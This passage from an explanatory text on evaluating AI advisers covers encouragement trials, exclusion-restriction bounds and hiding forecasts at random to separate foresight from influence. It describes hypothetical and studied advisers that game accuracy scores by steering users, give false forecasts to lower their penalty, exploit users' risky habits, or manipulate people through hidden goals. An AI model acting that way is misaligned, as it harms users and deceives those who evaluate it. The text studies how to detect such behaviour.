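Agreement between the two estimates doesn't prove validity either. If the email had a direct effect of 1 point and the call had a direct effect of 2 points, both estimates would be 5 points too high.

### Allowing for a direct effect of a stated size

An evaluator who doubts the exclusion restriction can ask how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, replace the assumption of no direct effect with a stated range. By the bias formula from the previous section,

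effect on compliers = (intention-to-treat effect − direct effect) / rise in take-up

In the careers service's trial, the intention-to-treat effect on the job rate was 4 points, and take-up rose by 40 points. If the message itself adds between 0 and 3 points to everyone's job rate, the effect of the course on compliers lies between (4 − 3)/0.4 = 2.5 points and 4/0.4 = 10 points. The course would have done harm only if the message's direct effect were above 4 points.

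These limits don't account for sampling error. With 1,000 users in each group, the 95% intervals for the two extremes together run from about −8 to 21 points. An evaluator can also assign a probability distribution to the direct effect, for example one in which 1 point is more likely than 3.

The range is only as credible as the reasons for choosing it. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld propose estimating the direct effect in a group whose take-up the instrument cannot change. This reduces the estimated effect of Catholic schooling on graduation from 25 percentage points to 1. The method assumes that the direct effect is the same in that group as in everyone else. They concede that this is a strong assumption, and that it is more plausible when people in the group cannot take up the treatment than when they choose not to.

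The direct effect also has to be measured precisely. Another of their examples uses whether a mother's first two children were boys as an instrument for family size among two million Dutch mothers. In a group of 22,548 mothers whose family size did not respond to having two boys, they found no significant direct effect, which they treat as consistent with a valid instrument. But subtracting that insignificant estimate changed the estimated effect of an extra child on mothers' employment from −2.9 to −4.9 points. They give the corrected figure a standard error of 2.1 points, after allowing for some uncertainty about the direct effect. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests the standard error would have been about 13 points if they had counted all the sampling error from the smaller group.

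### Worst cases

The economist Charles Manski's more cautious approach assumes only that unobserved outcomes lie within the possible range. When it is applied to the compliers in the careers trial without the exclusion restriction, the bounds are very wide. Of every 100 advised users, 60 took the course and 40 of them found work. Since 40 of the 60 are compliers, between 20 and 40 compliers found work. Among the 80 unadvised users who skipped the course, 32 found work, and between 0 and 32 of these were compliers. The recommendation could therefore have changed compliers' job rate by anywhere from −30 to +100 percentage points.

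Worst-case bounds can also give a range for the course's average effect on all users, which encouragement alone does not reveal. If we assume the exclusion restriction again, the range is −12 to +48 points. The true effect in the example is 8 points. Levis, Bonvini and colleagues credit Balke and Pearl with proving the tightest such bounds for yes-or-no outcomes in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*.

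Recent work offers options between making every assumption and making none. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives the tightest bounds on the complier effect when an evaluator allows either direct effects or defiers up to a stated limit. If up to 5 in every 100 careers users were defiers, and the message had no direct effect, the course's effect on compliers could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) relaxes the exclusion restriction without ruling out defiers. Defiers may matter especially for careers advice. *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (2024) estimates that job-search services raised women's later employment among compliers but, for most possible shares of defiers, lowered it among defiers.

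Some researchers instead use people's recorded traits to predict their response types and then estimate an effect for each type. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) does this for the flu-vaccination letters discussed earlier. It estimates that the letter lowered compliers' risk of a flu-related hospital visit by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 from the usual calculation, though neither estimate is clearly different from zero. This method doesn't need the exclusion restriction, but it assumes that people with the same recorded traits would fare alike whatever their type, which is close to the assumption that random encouragement was meant to avoid.

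### Messages that differ only in the advice

A better-designed trial can block some of these routes. The careers service could send the comparison group a message about job-hunting that is equally long and warm but doesn't mention the adviser or the course. Both groups would then get the same reminder and the same attention. This would not remove effects specific to the recommendation, such as a never-taker losing confidence when an AI tells her she needs training.

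The service also no longer learns what its recommendation achieves compared with sending no message, unless it adds a third group that gets none. If 48% of that group find work, compared with 51% of those who get the neutral message and 52% of those who get the recommendation, then 3 of the 4 points come from getting any friendly message. If the neutral message leaves enrolment at 20%, the estimated effect of the course falls to 2.5 points, which is the remaining 1 point divided by the 0.4 difference in enrolment.

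*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swiss trial that went further and gave both groups a recommendation. The trial covered 2,000 refugee cases, each a person or a family, that the migration authority placed between 2020 and 2023. For half the cases, placement officers saw the canton an algorithm had chosen to maximise employment. For the other half, they saw a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. The screen looked the same for both groups, and neither officers nor refugees knew which kind of recommendation a case had. Officers therefore had no reason to treat the two groups differently, except in where they sent them.

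Over three years, the control group worked in 22.3% of months, and refugees in the algorithm's group worked in 2.2 percentage points more (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33). Assignment to the algorithm's group raised the share of refugees placed in the canton it recommended by 88 percentage points, so the estimated effect of being placed there is only slightly larger than the effect of assignment, at 2.5 points.

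Even this design doesn't guarantee the exclusion restriction. Suppose the algorithm recommends Zurich, the officer overrides it and chooses Bern, and the random procedure would have sent the same family to Geneva. Assignment then changes where the family lives, even though it wouldn't live in Zurich either way. Officers overrode about 3% of recommendations, often for family or medical reasons that would have applied in either group. If assignment changed employment by 10 points in all of those cases, the 2.5-point estimate would be off by only about 0.3 points. Separate quotas also kept the two groups from competing for places in the same canton, but they could still compete for the same jobs.

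Most advisers advise the person whose outcome matters directly, so hiding the source of the advice is harder. But two versions of a chatbot can look identical and give different advice.

### Other changes to the design

The service can make the course easier to take instead of persuading people to take it. Everyone could see the same recommendation, while a random half also get a pre-filled form that needs one click. Both groups read the same wording, so it can't explain a difference between them. But the form saves always-takers time, which they may spend on applications, and some people who enrol with one click may never attend. The compliers are now people who enrol only when the paperwork is easier, and they may gain more or less than people persuaded by a warm message. This design also can't measure the effect of the adviser's words.

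To study the effect of an encouraging forecast as well, the service can randomise the forecast separately from the offer of a course place. If it controls the places, it can create four groups, with or without a place and with or without the forecast. If the forecast raises the job rate from 45% to 48% among people without a place, those 3 points cannot come from the course. Comparing people with and without a place, all of whom saw the forecast, then gives an estimate of the place's effect that is not inflated by the forecast's separate effect. The two may still interact, because encouragement may make people work harder on the course or disappoint those who can't join it.

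Recording how much people use an adviser, not just whether they ever use it, helps when encouragement makes existing users more active. Bansak and colleagues had three measures of placement, including the share of the three years that refugees spent in the recommended canton. Estimates using the three measures ranged only from 2.5 to 2.6 points because few people moved. Chatbot use varies far more, and one random encouragement cannot separate the benefit of starting from the benefit of using it more. *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) provides tests of whether an assignment affects an outcome only through a recorded channel, which can have several levels. Measures of use based on logs still miss unrecorded use, such as when an agent reads a suggestion and retypes it.

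When people share advice, the service can randomise whole towns, classes or teams. Friends in the same town then get the same treatment, so sharing distorts the comparison only if it crosses town borders. The estimated effect includes the effects people have on each other, and separating these from the effect of a person's own enrolment requires further assumptions. Randomising towns also makes the estimate less precise. If 5% of the variation in outcomes lies between towns, a trial with 50 users per town needs about 3.5 times as many users to match the precision of one that randomises individuals.

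Private encouragement is an alternative where the message is more likely to spread than the action. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) describes an online course whose organisers encouraged students to use a discussion forum, in some versions privately. Privacy makes it more plausible that each student responds only to her own message. Her posts can still affect everyone who reads the forum, and the design is meant to measure that effect.

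### When to report only the intention-to-treat effect

Leaving out the complier estimate is sensible when take-up barely rises and the message might affect the outcome by itself, when nobody has reliable records of who acted, or when the adviser changes its approach for people who won't take the action. In each case, dividing by the difference in take-up can turn a sound comparison into a precise-looking estimate of the wrong effect. Bansak and colleagues kept the intention-to-treat effect as their main result even though officers followed 97% of recommendations.

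The objection is that a user deciding whether to spend six weeks on the course needs to know how much the course itself would help, but this effect also depends on how persuasive the email is. A 4-point effect could come from an excellent course with a dull email or a mediocre course with a persuasive one.

The objection raises the right question, but the complier estimate answers it only if the exclusion restriction roughly holds. Publishing the rise in take-up beside the 4 points lets readers apply their own range of direct effects. If every reasonable range leaves the value of the course in doubt, the service would do better to allocate course places by lottery.

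## Separating foresight from influence by withholding advice at random

To test whether an adviser's high match rate comes from foresight or influence, an evaluator can hide a random share of the forecasts from users and check how often the hidden ones come true. Random encouragement can't separate the two, though it can show how a course affects compliers.

### Forecasts that make themselves accurate

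A hypothetical careers adviser has no information about its users. It tosses a coin for each of 1,000 people and tells half of them that they have an 80% chance of finding work and the other half that they have a 20% chance. The high forecast encourages the first group to apply widely, and 80% of them find work. The low forecast discourages the second group, and 20% of them find work. Without a forecast, 50% of each group would have found work.

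Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if the events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The coin-tossing adviser is perfectly calibrated but has no foresight. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within chosen groups too, such as people over 50 or people with savings. The adviser would also meet this standard if its forecasts affected every group equally.

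Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that pass a large collection of strict calibration tests, no matter how the forecasts influence the outcomes. The algorithm may have to choose partly at random between forecasts.

Perdomo also shows that passing a calibration test can mean little. In one example, the event's real chance is always one percentage point from the forecast. A forecast of 20% makes the chance 21%, a forecast of 70% makes it 69%, and a forecast of exactly 50% makes it 51%. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average. This forecaster passes every calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Yet the outcome is close to a coin toss, so the forecaster's Brier score is about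 0.25, where 0 is perfect. A forecaster who always announced 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and get a much better score of 0.01. In this example, a forecaster can therefore improve an accuracy score by influencing the outcome, and calibration tests do not detect that influence.

Researchers call the study of forecasts that change what they predict "performative prediction". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the field and describe two ways for a forecasting model to score well, which they call learning and steering. A model can fit the world as it is, or it can push the world into a state that is easier to predict. They split a new model's error accordingly:

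error once in use = error under current conditions + change in error because the model changes conditions

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody sees them, from public ones. Hiding an adviser's forecasts from a random half of its users makes the forecasts for those users private.

### Hiding half of the forecasts

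For each user, the adviser recommends an action and makes a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether the user will find work within six months. It records both before a coin toss decides whether the user sees them. Six months later, someone who doesn't know how the coin landed checks each user's outcome against the forecast.

The adviser must not know the result of the toss either. Otherwise, it could make safe forecasts for users who would never see them and ambitious ones for users it could influence. The two groups would have different kinds of forecasts, so comparing their match rates would mean little.

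Suppose two advisers each go through such a trial, with 1,000 users in each group.

| Matches between forecast and outcome | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Shown, followers | 540 of 600 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| Shown, non-followers | 260 of 400 (65%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| Shown, everyone | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Hidden, everyone | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

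Without the bottom row, the advisers look identical, because both have a match rate of 80% and a gap of 25 percentage points between followers and non-followers.

The hidden group also contains about 600 people who would have followed the advice and 400 who would not. The evaluator can't tell them apart but needs only the totals. If seeing the advice makes no difference to non-followers, about 260 of the 400 would match in the hidden group too. For adviser A, that leaves 800 − 260 = 540 matches among the 600 would-be followers, or 90%. This is the same rate as among followers who saw the advice, so selection accounts for the whole 25-point gap.

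For adviser B, the same subtraction leaves 600 − 260 = 340 matches among the 600 would-be followers, or 56.7%. Showing them the advice raised their match rate to 90%, an effect of 33.3 points. If nobody had seen the advice, followers would have matched 8.3 points less often than non-followers, so selection made adviser B's influence look smaller than it was:

25 = 33.3 − 8.3

Dividing the 20-point difference between the groups by the 60% of users who follow the advice also gives 33.3 points. This is the same calculation used in encouragement trials. But the result is an average over all followers, including any who would have acted the same way without the advice. If 200 of the 600 followers would have done so and the advice has no other effect on them, all 200 extra matches come from the other 400, and the effect on those 400 is 50 points.

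Chance also affects estimates from groups of this size. The 95% interval for adviser B's effect on followers runs from about 27 to 40 points. Adviser A's runs from about −6 to 6, so the trial rules out a large net influence but not a small one.

### What the comparison assumes

The 20-point difference between adviser B's groups needs few assumptions beyond random assignment, but attributing all of it to followers also assumes that seeing the forecast doesn't affect non-followers. As with encouragement, this assumption can be false. If seeing the forecast also raised non-followers' match rate by 10 points, they would account for 4 of the 20 points, and the effect on followers would be 26.7 points instead of 33.3. Interpreting adviser A's result requires the same assumption. If A's forecasts annoyed non-followers into proving them wrong and lowered their match rate by 15 points, the forecasts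 must have raised followers' match rate by 10 points to keep the total at 800.

This assumption is easier to defend when the person who receives the advice is not the person whose outcome is being studied. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses an experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. The people under arrest did not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation, so the analysis assumes that it could affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision. That assumption could fail if a judge mentioned the recommendation in court. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the experiment as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect those decisions.

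The subtraction also assumes that people in the hidden group do not learn what the adviser recommended or forecast, though they may take the recommended action for their own reasons. If a staff member tells a user her forecast, she is effectively in the shown group even though she is counted in the hidden one.

Even when both assumptions hold, the difference in match rates measures only net influence. If adviser A's forecasts turned 100 misses into matches and 100 matches into misses, the total would still be 800. Comparing the groups separately for each type of forecast can reveal some of these opposing effects. For example, an optimistic forecast may encourage people and so come true more often, while a pessimistic one may spur people to prove it wrong.

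*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a different experiment, which gives each person a random yes-or-no prediction and compares the outcomes. It can detect influence before anyone has trained a forecasting model. But a careers service that ran it would have to tell a random half of its users that they won't find work. If the service withheld real forecasts at random instead, every forecast it showed would be one the adviser had made for that person.

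Their formula for the minimum sample size also applies to match rates. If p₁ is the match rate when shown and p₀ the match rate when hidden, then with the usual 5% significance level

users per group = 3.84 × [2(p₁ + p₀) − (p₁ + p₀)²] / [2(p₁ − p₀)²]

For adviser B's rates of 80% and 60%, this gives about 40 users per group, and for rates of 80% and 78%, about 3,200. These sizes are too low for a reliable trial. The expected difference would only just reach significance, so a trial would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many users. A service with a few hundred users could therefore detect the effect of an adviser like B, but not of one that changes outcomes by 2 percentage points. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small for a given trial to detect "regions of indistinguishability".

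### Hidden sepsis alerts in five hospitals

SCREEN, the stepped-wedge trial of a rule-based alert mentioned earlier, hid alerts in this way on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), the software gave a patient one point each for systolic blood pressure of 100 or lower, a breathing rate of at least 22 a minute, and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours triggered a "possible sepsis" alert.

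The researchers randomised 45 wards in groups of five. The software generated alerts for every ward from the start but hid them at first, and the researchers planned to make them visible to another group every two months. They could therefore compare patients who met the alert rule under hidden and visible alerts, instead of comparing doctors who responded to an alert with doctors who did not, as the developers of TREWS had done.

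Critical Care Reviews summarises the results, which cover 60,055 admissions between October 2019 and July 2021. The table compares patients who triggered an alert.

| Patients who triggered an alert | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

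A hospital that showed every alert might credit the alerts with all the fluids that patients received in the next 12 hours. The hidden alerts suggest that almost half of those patients would have received fluids anyway. Among patients who received antibiotics, the share is almost nine-tenths.

But the two groups of patients differed. The alert went off for 14.6% of patients on wards with visible alerts and 17.6% on wards with hidden ones. A patient's first alert goes off whether or not staff can see it, so most of this difference probably reflects other changes on the wards. Visible alerts became more common as the trial went on, and the pandemic changed who was in hospital. For example, 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had Covid-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% on wards with hidden alerts.

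These changes also make the effect on deaths uncertain. In the raw figures, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with hidden alerts. After the researchers adjusted for the ward, the period and other factors, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%). The evidence of benefit therefore depends on how well the statistical model accounts for changes over time. Choosing at random which patients had visible alerts would have avoided this problem, but staff who saw alerts for some patients might have become more watchful with the rest.

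Wards with visible alerts also got regular feedback on their response times, with meetings to discuss improvements. Any effect on deaths is therefore the combined effect of the alerts, feedback and meetings.

Nurses saw some of the alerts that were meant to be hidden. In the hidden group, they acknowledged alerts for 12% of the patients who triggered one, compared with 73% in the visible group. Critical Care Reviews suggests that some patients had moved to wards with visible alerts or were on wards that were switching over. If 12% of adviser B's hidden group saw their forecasts and responded as the shown group did, the hidden group's match rate would rise from 60% to 62.4%, and the difference between the groups would shrink from 20 points to 17.6.

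SCREEN measured treatment and deaths, but not how often the alert was right. A match rate for sepsis alerts would have another problem, because doctors find more sepsis when they look for it. Visible alerts appear to have led to more blood cultures, so they could also lead to more diagnoses and a higher match rate, even if no more patients had sepsis. A fair comparison would require testing patients in both groups the same way.

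### When a forecast allows for being read

An adviser can be good at forecasting and still have a low match rate in the hidden group. Suppose a user will take the course and find work if advised to, but will otherwise skip it and stay unemployed. The forecast "you will find work" is right if she sees it and wrong if she doesn't. An adviser that perfectly predicted how every user would respond could make many such forecasts, which would give it a low hidden match rate. Adviser B may therefore be very good at predicting how people respond to advice, or it may simply be persuasive.

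Only 60% of adviser B's forecasts would have been accurate if users had not seen them, so its foresight is 60% by the definition used so far. This figure covers only the forecasts B made, and B may have more information about its users than those forecasts reflect.

An adviser could instead make every forecast as if nobody would read it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes training a question-answering system to do this by hiding a small random share of its answers from people and rewarding it only for the accuracy of those, so that it gains nothing by influencing readers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a version in which a coin toss decides whether people read the answer. The reward is zero if they read it and depends on its accuracy if they don't. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking a model what would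 happen if a random number generator had told people to ignore the model's output.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such a forecast describes a situation that no longer holds once someone reads it. A user who learns that she would probably have stayed unemployed without advice still doesn't know what will happen now that she has it.

The alternative is a forecast that remains correct after people have read it, but there may be several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. A forecast of 10% would deter investors and one of 90% would attract them, so either would prove accurate, and a forecaster who picks one is helping to decide the company's future. Heitzig proposes that the forecaster instead report a range of probabilities chosen by a rule fixed in advance,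 so that it can't use its choice of answer to influence the outcome. Under some conditions, one end of the range is the chance of success if the forecaster gives no answer, and the other is a chance that would be accurate if announced. A range is less precise than a single probability, and a wide one may not help the founder much.

### Two forecasts for each user

Before the coin toss, the adviser can record two forecasts for each user, one assuming she sees the advice and one assuming she doesn't. Only the first is ever shown to users. Because the coin toss decides who sees the advice, each forecast can be tested on a random sample of users.

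To measure influence, the evaluator can score the forecast for advised users in both groups, as before. Adviser B's match rates are still 80% in the group that saw the advice and 60% in the hidden group. Scoring the forecast for unadvised users in the hidden group shows how well the adviser can predict what people do on their own. If that forecast matches for 800 of the 1,000 users in the hidden group, adviser B can predict outcomes both with and without its advice, and its 60% came from testing the forecast for advised users on people who didn't see the advice.

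A low score on the second forecast would be harder to interpret, because some outcomes are less predictable than others. If almost everyone who takes the course finds work, their outcomes are easy to forecast, but outcomes for people left to themselves may vary widely. The adviser's score can be compared with that of a rule that always forecasts the more common outcome. If 60% of the hidden group find work, forecasting work for everyone would be right 60% of the time, so an adviser that does no better has shown no skill at telling users apart.

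If the adviser gives probabilities with and without its advice, the difference between them predicts its influence. Suppose it gives one set of users a 70% chance of finding a job with the advice and 40% without it, and gives another set 70% either way. If these forecasts are accurate, users who were shown the advice should have a job rate about 30 points higher than users who weren't in the first set, and nearly the same rate in the second. The evaluator can check these differences for sets of users, but never for one person.

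### Separate forecasts for each action

The adviser could also make a conditional forecast for each action. As in the Covid-19 example, such forecasts can stay correct even if they change what people choose, provided that they affect the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary if the evaluator knows only which factors affect which, because whenever it fails, those factors could combine in a way that leaves no correct conditional forecast.

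Selection is a common reason for a forecast to fail once it is published. In the careers service's trial, the people who took the course without advice were all always-takers, and 80% of them found work. Suppose the adviser publishes that figure as its forecast for anyone who takes the course, and this persuades the compliers to enrol. Then only 66.7% of course-takers find work. The course works as well as before, but the forecast is wrong because publishing it changed who takes the course.

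Hiding forecasts at random can test for this. If Boeken and colleagues' condition holds, people who take the course should find work equally often in the shown and hidden groups, apart from chance differences. Here the rates are 66.7% and 80%, so the condition does not hold. Equal rates would support the condition but not prove it, because a forecast could attract weaker candidates and also encourage them, leaving the average unchanged. If the service allocated places by lottery and everyone complied, the forecast could not change who takes the course, but it could still affect how hard they work.

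Even when the condition holds, scoring only the forecast for the chosen action can reward a false forecast. Boeken and colleagues give an example, adapted from earlier work, that can be restated for the course. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of finding work if she takes the course and a 25% chance if she skips it, and she will choose whichever option has the higher forecast. If the adviser forecasts honestly, she takes the course and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the adviser instead forecasts only 20% with the course, she skips it, so the false forecast is never tested and her chance of finding work is halved. The adviser's expected penalty nevertheless falls to about 0.19, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

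One remedy that Boeken and colleagues discuss is to score the adviser mainly on how well the user fares by her own standards. In this example, the adviser then earns 0.5 on average for being honest and 0.25 for the false forecast. They show that the scorer can add a small reward for accuracy without bringing back the incentive to mislead, as long as that reward is smaller than the gap in value between any two actions. The scorer therefore needs to know roughly how large that gap is.

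Another remedy is to remove the part of the Brier penalty that comes from unavoidable uncertainty. If p is the real chance and f the forecast, the expected penalty is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part is 0.25 for taking the course and about 0.19 for skipping it. Scoring only the first part removes the reward for steering users towards predictable outcomes, but it still doesn't penalise a false forecast about an action that nobody takes. The evaluator also needs repeated outcomes under the same forecast to estimate the first part.

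### What existing records can reveal

Many companies will have records from an adviser that always showed its forecasts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when such records are enough to estimate what would happen to a person with features x if the adviser gave her a different forecast ŷ. In their notation, this is

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

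where "do" means setting the forecast from outside instead of letting the model choose it.

The company must at least have recorded each forecast alongside the person's features and outcome. These records are usually not enough, because an ordinary adviser gives everyone with the same features the same forecast, just as it gives them the same recommendation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect can be recovered.

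Some systems add random noise to their forecasts to protect people's privacy. People with the same features then get different forecasts, and an evaluator can compare their outcomes. This works only for forecasts that each kind of person had some chance of receiving. If the noise is only a few points, the evaluator can't learn what would happen if someone with a 30% forecast were told 90%. Withholding forecasts at random works on the same principle, except that some people get no forecast.

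**A forecasting model more complex than the process it predicts.** Suppose a user's earnings depend on her experience in a straight line, plus some multiple of the forecast, while the adviser's forecast follows a curve:

earnings = 2x + 3ŷ, where ŷ = x² + x

The records will show earnings of 5x + 3x². If experience on its own can produce only a straight line, the curved part must come from the forecast, so the forecast's multiplier is 3. Subtracting the forecast's contribution leaves 2x for experience. But if the direct effect of experience is also curved, this method counts part of that effect as influence, and we can't detect the error from the records alone.

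An adviser may give its forecast as a category, telling people only that they are "likely" or "unlikely" to find work. An evaluator can then compare people just above and just below the boundary between categories, as with a cut-off for recommendations. To extend the result to everyone, the evaluator must assume that the forecast adds the same amount to each person's outcome, whatever their features.

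Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census data to which they had added simulated influence. In each of the three situations, a model that took the earlier forecasts as an input predicted outcomes under a new forecasting model well. When none of the conditions held, adding the forecasts made its predictions worse. The researchers recommend using such estimates for small changes to an adviser, because estimates for larger changes depend more on the assumptions.

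All three results also assume that an adviser influences people only through the forecast it records. A chatbot's tone, examples and persistence can also affect people, and a company that stored only "80% chance of work" would miss those effects. A trial that withholds the whole conversation would include those effects, but it would not show which part made the difference.

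## What these experiments cannot show about an adviser that steers outcomes

Suppose the careers service randomised the recommendation in its trial, the recommendation affected employment only through the course, and the 10-point effect among compliers is correct. The service now wants to announce that its adviser helps users find work.

### The users an encouragement cannot reach

The 10-point figure applies to only 40 of every 100 users. Leaving out the other 60 matters more when a trial studies the use of the adviser itself, because the always-takers are then the adviser's most regular users, and an adviser that steers people may influence them most.

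Suppose a savings app emails a random half of its customers, suggesting they try its AI adviser. Of every 100 customers, 20 already use it daily and 30 start because of the email. Over the next year, the adviser earns each new user £100 but costs each daily user £400, because it has learned which risky trades they find hard to resist. The daily users lose the same amount whether or not they were emailed, so their losses cancel out when the two groups are compared. The trial's estimate is a gain of £100 per user, even though users in the emailed group lost an average of £100 each.

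The company could study the daily users by paying a random half of them to stop for a few months. Those who accepted would be the compliers in this trial. But the trial would estimate only the effect of continuing to use the adviser. If two years of advice had already given people a taste for risky trades, that taste would persist in both halves, and comparing them would again miss it.

Economists have long disagreed about how useful an effect on compliers is for anyone else. *An introduction to flexible methods for policy evaluation* (2019) gives two conditions under which it equals the average effect on everybody. The first is that all response types have the same average outcome with the action and the same average outcome without it. The second, weaker condition is that they have the same average effect. An evaluator can partly check the first condition, and it fails in the careers trial,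 where always-takers find work more often than compliers who take the course. The effects could still be equal, but *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that extending the estimate to always-takers and never-takers requires further assumptions.

Marginal treatment effects make those assumptions explicit. Imagine all the users in a line, from 0 for the person keenest to take the course to 1 for the most reluctant. Without the recommendation, the first 20% enrol, and with it, the first 60% do. If U is a user's place in the line, the marginal treatment effect is the average effect at that place:

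MTE(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U = u]

James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil showed that many familiar effects are weighted averages of these, as *A Computational Approach to Identification of Treatment Effects for Policy Evaluation* (2020) explains. In the careers trial, the LATE averages them over the range 0.2 to 0.6, the effect on all advised users who enrol over 0 to 0.6, and the effect on all users over 0 to 1.

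One coin toss lets the evaluator measure the average effect over only one range of reluctance. To estimate the effect for everyone else, the evaluator has to assume how job rates change with reluctance. Suppose they fall in a straight line as reluctance rises, both with and without the course. The trial provides two points on each line. With the course, 80% of always-takers and 60% of compliers find work. Without it, 50% of compliers and 30% of never-takers do. Extending both lines gives the estimates below.

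| Users | Place in line | Effect if the lines are straight | True effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 0 to 0.2 | 15 points | 10 points |
| Compliers | 0.2 to 0.6 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Never-takers | 0.6 to 1 | 3.3 points | 5 points |
| Everyone | 0 to 1 | 8.3 points | 8 points |

The overall figure is nearly right, but the figure for always-takers is 1.5 times the true value. Curves could fit the same data equally well. Without an assumed shape, the method gives only the worst-case range of −12 to +48 points. The method also needs the exclusion restriction, and ordering everyone along a single line assumes there are no defiers.

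Encouragements of different strengths would reveal more of the line, but *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity* (2024) notes that instruments rarely vary enough to cover all of it. *Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs* (2025) adds that the usual confidence intervals for estimates extrapolated to the rest of the line are often too narrow when the instrument changes take-up only a little, even if it easily passes the standard test of strength. Even a perfect curve would describe only the effect of taking the course, not how the adviser had influenced its always-takers before the trial began.

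### Three advisers with the same match rate

Suppose an experiment hides forecasts from users at random and finds that outcomes match the forecasts 80% of the time when users see them and 60% of the time when they don't. This doesn't show that the adviser manipulates people, as a critic might claim, because good instructions have the same effect. For example, a bread recipe's prediction that the loaf will rise comes true far more often for cooks who can read the recipe.

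*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. A match rate cannot distinguish the two because it records where people ended up, not how the adviser got them there.

Suppose three careers advisers each forecast that every user will be in work in six months. Adviser C helps people apply for the kind of job they want. Adviser D sends them to an agency that offers warehouse shifts to almost anyone, so the forecast is likely to come true. Adviser E sends them to the same agency, but first convinces many of them that they really want warehouse work. Before the trial, and before meeting any adviser, all the users wrote down the kind of job they wanted.

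| Outcome, per 100 users | Forecast hidden | Adviser C | Adviser D | Adviser E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work, as forecast | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| In warehouse work | 15 | 15 | 55 | 55 |
| In the kind of job they named before the trial | 40 | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| In the kind of job they now say they want | 40 | 60 | 25 | 70 |

The jobs people named beforehand distinguish adviser C from advisers D and E. D and E produce identical jobs, so the service can distinguish them only by asking users what they want now. If it asked only that question, E would look like the best of the three.

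A developer could build adviser D without meaning to. Perdomo gives an example of a forecaster whose announcements change the odds of an event. The announcement with the best accuracy score was the one that made the event almost impossible. Perdomo argues that accuracy alone is a poor goal in such cases, and notes that developers can instead choose a score that rewards a particular outcome. Scoring the adviser on whether users get the job they named would remove D's advantage. The service would have to record those jobs before the first conversation, or the adviser could raise its score by persuading people to name jobs that are easier to get.

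Adviser E may have got its results by teaching users something true, such as how many night shifts a nurse works. To find out, an evaluator could check the adviser's statements, tell users what it is rewarded for, let them hear from an independent source, and then ask them again what they want. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on beliefs in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They told language models to argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase.

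This check can mislead in both directions. A correction may be so persuasive that people abandon a sound conclusion, and someone who still prefers warehouse work after doing it for a year may just have got used to it.

Researchers can identify manipulation more directly when they write the adviser's instructions themselves. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral adviser, an adviser with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, or an adviser with both that goal and a set of psychological tactics. Before and after the conversation, participants rated four options in each of several imaginary decisions, with one option designed to be the best. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post on the version published that September, mentions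 choosing a fitness tracker and handling a fight with a close friend.

In the financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative adviser. For the neutral adviser, the preprint gives 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract. In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative advisers and 13% with the neutral one. The tactics made little difference to these rates, so the hidden goal was enough to move people toward harmful options.

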